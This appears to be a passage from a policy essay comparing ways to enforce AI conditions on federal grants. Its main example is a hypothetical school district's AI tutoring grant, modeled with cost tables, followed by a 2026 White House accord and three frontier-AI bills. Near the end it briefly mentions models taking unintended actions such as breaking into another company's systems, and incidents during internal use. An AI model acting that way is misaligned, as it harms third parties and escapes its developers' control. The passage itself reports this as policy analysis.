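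States had reason for the lower estimate. When a draft of the order leaked in late 2025, Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations* reported that states were widely expected to lose the non-deployment money regardless. Roth and Lutnick later said that states would probably get it, but the repeated delays gave states little reason to believe them. By holding back every state's money, NTIA gave each state less reason to repeal its law.

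### What would show that the threat worked

The threat could have kept lawmakers from introducing some bills, and a count of new laws would not include those. Records from the time would be better evidence. They would show that the threat played a part if, for example, a budget estimate listed lost broadband money as a cost of an AI bill, or a governor cited the order in a veto message.

Researchers could also compare states, much as Cascio and colleagues did with school grants in the 1960s. Some states have far more non-deployment money at stake than others, partly because their construction bids came in lower. If the threat worked, states with more to lose should have cut back more on AI laws.

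Suppose, with invented numbers, that states with large sums at stake passed 40 AI laws in 2025 and 36 in 2026, while the other states went from 60 to 66. The first group would have passed 10 percent fewer laws and the second 10 percent more, which would suggest an effect even though the total rose from 100 to 102. Comparing each group with its own past matters because rural states may have both more broadband money and less interest in regulating AI.

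Such a study would still need to separate the effect of the broadband threat from that of the lawsuits, since legislators in every state could see what had happened in Colorado.

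## One AI grant condition under each remedy

Trump's broadband order tried to use federal money to weaken state AI rules, but a grant can also require its recipient to take more care with AI. The U.S. Department of Education already encourages schools to spend federal money on AI. In a letter of July 22, 2025, it told grant recipients that existing programs can pay for AI teaching materials, AI-enhanced tutoring and AI career advice, provided the spending meets each program's legal requirements. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that the letter also set out principles under which AI projects should be led by educators, ethical, accessible to people with disabilities, transparent, and compliant with federal privacy law.

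None of these principles tells a district what it must do before pupils use a tool. The department's summary of the letter mentions no test that a tool must pass and no duty to report failures. Under the clear-notice rule, the department would struggle to withhold money because a district's AI tutor was not "ethical" enough. Suppose that Congress instead gives a district $4 million for AI tutoring tools and attaches this condition:

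> The district shall test each AI tutoring tool for privacy and accuracy, using the method in Appendix A, and file the results with the Department before pupils use the tool. The district shall report any serious incident to the Department within 72 hours of learning of it.

An appendix would define a serious incident, such as a tool showing one pupil's records to another or encouraging self-harm. The 72 hours would start when the district learns of the incident, because the standard vendor agreement lets a company delay its notice by not confirming a breach.

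### What skipping the tests saves

All figures in this example are assumed. The district buys four tools and spends $10,000 on a privacy review of each. To test accuracy, teachers check 1,000 of each tool's answers at six minutes per answer, which takes 100 hours per tool and costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. The reviews and accuracy tests cost $60,000 in total, or 1.5 percent of the grant.

A district that cares only about money will skip the tests if it expects to lose less than $60,000 by doing so. The chance of a sanction has two parts:

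**expected cost = chance of detection × chance of a sanction after detection × size of the sanction**

| Remedy | Size | Chance after detection | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | $4,000,000 | 1% | Generous, since there is no known cutoff under FERPA |
| Partial withholding | $400,000, one of ten payments | 25% | HEW ended six of 23 cases with a cutoff under its smaller desegregation program |
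| Fine | $200,000 | 25% | Generous, since only one in 60 of HHS's own HIPAA reviews ended in a payment |
| Private suit | $600,000 | 4% | $1,000 each for 500 pupils, as in California's chatbot law, plus $100,000 for their lawyers |
| Repayment clause | $800,000 | 50% | The department can deduct the money from next year's allocation |
| False-claims suit | $323,080 | 30% | Three times the $60,000 saved, plus the minimum penalty for ten payments |

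The private suit has only a 4 percent chance because pupils must first suffer an injury. That figure multiplies a 10 percent chance that an untested tool injures 500 pupils by a 40 percent chance that their suit succeeds. The repayment figure has the least evidence behind it, since an agency that cares about pupils may waive the clause.

Under staged payment, the department pays $400,000 at the start and releases the other $3.6 million once the district has filed its test results. If officials withhold the money nine times out of ten when results are missing, a district that never files would lose $3.24 million on average, and nobody has to investigate the district.

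| Remedy | Expected cost if detection is 50% | 20% | 5% | Detection needed to make testing cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged payment, nothing filed | $3,240,000 | $3,240,000 | $3,240,000 | None |
| Repayment clause | $200,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 15% |
| Partial withholding | $50,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | 60% |
| False-claims suit | $48,500 | $19,400 | $4,800 | 62% |
| Fine | $25,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | Not even 100% is enough |
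| Full cutoff | $20,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | Not even 100% is enough |
| Private suit | $12,000 | $4,800 | $1,200 | Not even 100% is enough |

The order of the rows depends heavily on the assumptions. If the department cut off funds in half the cases it found, close to HEW's rate in its early desegregation cases, the expected cost of the full cutoff would be $100,000 even at 5 percent detection. At the same detection rate, the expected cost of the false-claims suit to the district would be about $182,000 if a court treated the whole grant as the government's loss.

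### When detection is low

When the chance of detection falls from 50 to 5 percent, the expected cost of every sanction that depends on detection falls by 90 percent. The repayment clause's expected cost falls the most in dollars, from more than three times the cost of the tests to a third of it.

In practice, the private suit loses the most deterrent effect. The table's figure depends on one family finding out and suing on behalf of all 500 pupils. If each family has to find out for itself, a 5 percent detection rate means about 25 do. Their claims total $25,000, but their lawyers cost $100,000. Unless the district must pay those lawyers, nobody sues and the district's expected cost is zero.

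The low chance of detection weakens the false-claims suit least, because the people who can bring it already know about the violation. Suppose that six employees know the district skipped the tests and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent, roughly five times the chance of detection if the department audited one district in 20. Penn State's case began with such an insider, the former chief information officer of its research laboratory.

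Two remedies can also be combined. If one district in 20 is audited, the repayment clause has an expected cost of $20,000, and the false-claims suit, at 26 percent, adds about $25,700. The total of $45,700 is still less than the cost of the tests. Auditing one district in ten raises the total to about $65,700, which makes testing cheaper, as long as a court does not subtract one payment from the other.

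Staged payment avoids the detection problem only if the results are genuine. A district could invent them and collect the money, but it would then have made a specific false statement to get paid, and the government could show that it had refused to pay without the results. Both facts would help the government meet the *Escobar* test of whether a condition really affects payment. If they doubled the chance of winning a false-claims suit to 60 percent, the detection rate needed to make testing cheaper than skipping it would fall from 62 to 31 percent.

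Staged payment also eases the enforcer's dilemma, since pupils do not lose lessons they already have. HEW had the same advantage when its school grants were new. But if officials take six months to read the results, pupils wait six months for their tutors. The broadband program shows how long a federal agency can hold back everyone's money.

The 72-hour rule has another weakness, because a district that skipped the tests and then has an incident will hide it. Reporting the incident reveals the missing tests and leads to an expected repayment of $400,000, while hiding it has an expected cost of only $80,000 at 20 percent detection. If districts that reported on time had to repay only $100,000, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $50,000, and reporting would become the better choice. In general, the share of the sanction that a reporting district still pays must be smaller than its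 chance of getting caught.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Who detects | Who starts it | Who pays | Size | Speed | Legal hurdle | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | Auditors, complainants | The department | The district and its pupils | $4,000,000 | Years | Notice, a hearing and failed persuasion | Officials never impose it |
| Staged payment | The official who checks for results | Nobody, since the money waits | The district, through delay | $3,600,000 | Weeks | Congress must authorize the condition | The district invents results |
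| Partial withholding | Auditors, complainants | The department | The district | $400,000 | Months to years | Notice and usually a hearing | Officials send another warning |
| Fine | Auditors, incident reports | The department | The district | $200,000 | Up to six years or so | Clear consent to fines, and possibly a jury | Fines are too rare to matter |
| Private suit | Pupils and parents | An injured pupil | The district | $1,000 per pupil, plus lawyers | Years | A clearly worded right and a real injury | Families never find out |
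| Repayment clause | Auditors | The department | The district | $800,000 | About a year | A clear sum that does not look like a punishment | Officials waive it |
| False-claims suit | Employees | An employee or the Justice Department | The district | $323,080 or far more | Two to three years | A knowing falsehood that affected payment | The department knew and kept paying |

The speeds for the fine and the full cutoff are based on HHS's case against Providence and the HEW cases that GAO reviewed. The hurdle for the repayment clause comes from ordinary contract law, under which courts can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss.

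### Certainty and severity

The formula treats a 50 percent chance of losing $100,000 and a 5 percent chance of losing $1 million as the same threat, but people may not. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, that the chance of getting caught deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment. If superintendents think the same way, a modest repayment that follows most audits would deter more than the table suggests, and a rare funding cutoff would deter less.

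Most of this evidence comes from policing, whereas a school district makes decisions in meetings, often with a lawyer present. Nagin's conclusion is also about the risk of getting caught, and he had far less evidence on whether reliably penalizing those who are caught matters. FERPA's threat failed because getting caught did not reliably lead to a penalty.

Research on workplaces comes closer to the district's situation. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared randomly inspected workplaces in California with similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. But inspectors also tell employers what is wrong, so some of the improvement probably came from advice, which FERPA's findings letters also provide.

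Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) is better evidence that fear changes behavior. After the federal workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers who faced large fines, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers of an employer named in a release. This supports Pasachoff's argument that one sanction can influence many other recipients, and Vance's view that publishing a letter to one school would help. The effect might be weaker for districts, which do not compete for workers and customers as companies do.

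### Small sanctions first

Many regulators start with advice and impose harsher measures only on those who keep breaking the rules. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a pyramid with persuasion at the base and severe sanctions at the top, and argued that persuasion works better when the regulator can escalate. FERPA allows this kind of escalation, but the privacy office rarely went beyond persuasion.

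Small sanctions can backfire. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten day care centers in Haifa, Israel, six of which began fining parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care. A district that pays a $20,000 fine after saving $60,000 on tests could treat its fine the same way.

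Evidence on small but reliable sanctions is mixed. Hawaii's HOPE program promptly jailed people on probation for a few days after each violation. In a randomized trial, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) found that 21 percent of HOPE participants were arrested again within a year, compared with 47 percent of people on ordinary probation. But when Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on more than 1,500 people at four sites in other states, it did not reduce arrests overall. The Hawaii result may have depended on a committed judge and well-organized staff, which a federal grant office can't count on having.

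An agency can also use past violations to decide whom to audit. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) showed that a regulator with small penalties can still achieve a good deal of compliance by inspecting past violators more often. Suppose the district gets a similar grant each year, and any district caught skipping tests faces an audit in each of the next three years. If caught, the district would have to do three years of tests it might otherwise have skipped, at a cost of $180,000. With the repayment clause, the chance of detection needed to make testing cheaper than skipping it falls from 15 percent to about 10 percent. The department could do this without hiring more auditors by sending the ones it has to districts that have already broken the rule.

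### The White House Accord

Federal proposals for companies that build the most advanced AI models rely on a different mix of remedies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

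The accord had no deadlines until December 3. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that companies face no penalty for missing their deadlines.

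The accord therefore relies on promises, like the Student Privacy Pledge, which Illuminate signed years before its breach. Auditors should make broken promises easier to spot, however. A company that falsely and publicly claimed to have met the commitments might also face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, as Illuminate did.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, examined this problem in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The reports became more accurate, and those plants polluted less. The district's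 tests raise the same issue if the vendor chooses the tester.

Two weeks before the companies signed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, made a similar objection in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They called the companies' voluntary transparency commitments a step forward but wanted mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards.

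### Three bills in Congress

Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main remedy | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
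|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promises, with no penalty | Auditors the companies hire | In effect, with the first deadline on December 31 |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Revised version released |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organizations | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding standards, civil penalties, release blocks and liability | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

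Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the original July 2026 version but has not formally joined the new one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, describes it mainly as a way for the government to see what companies are doing. That version would have required developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

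An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, set fines of up to $1 million a day, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The maximum fine is about 0.7 percent of daily revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and such a company might pay it to keep a profitable model on the market.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it, much as the district in the example could not collect its $3.6 million until it had filed its results. The regulator would not have to search for violations, because a public release without approval would be obvious, but it would still have to judge whether the tests were sound. Approval before release also does little about models that a company uses only internally, and some of the recent incidents occurred during internal use.

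The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them inside or outside the firm, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties. Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said the aim was that safety "never depends on a company's promise."

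Of the bill's measures, liability depends least on the administration's priorities, since a third party could presumably sue even if the regulator did nothing. But it has the same weakness as the private suit in the example, because a company cannot sue the developer if it never learns which model broke into its systems. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law.

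It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Neither the sponsors' announcements nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions withholding federal money. The bills would regulate companies directly, as HIPAA regulates hospitals, so the limits on funding conditions would not apply.

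The bills would still leave the district's pupils with little protection. They address advanced models and catastrophic risks, but a tutor that runs on a carefully tested model can mark correct answers wrong or show one pupil's essays to another. Neither the accord nor the bills would require the district to test the tutor itself for such faults.
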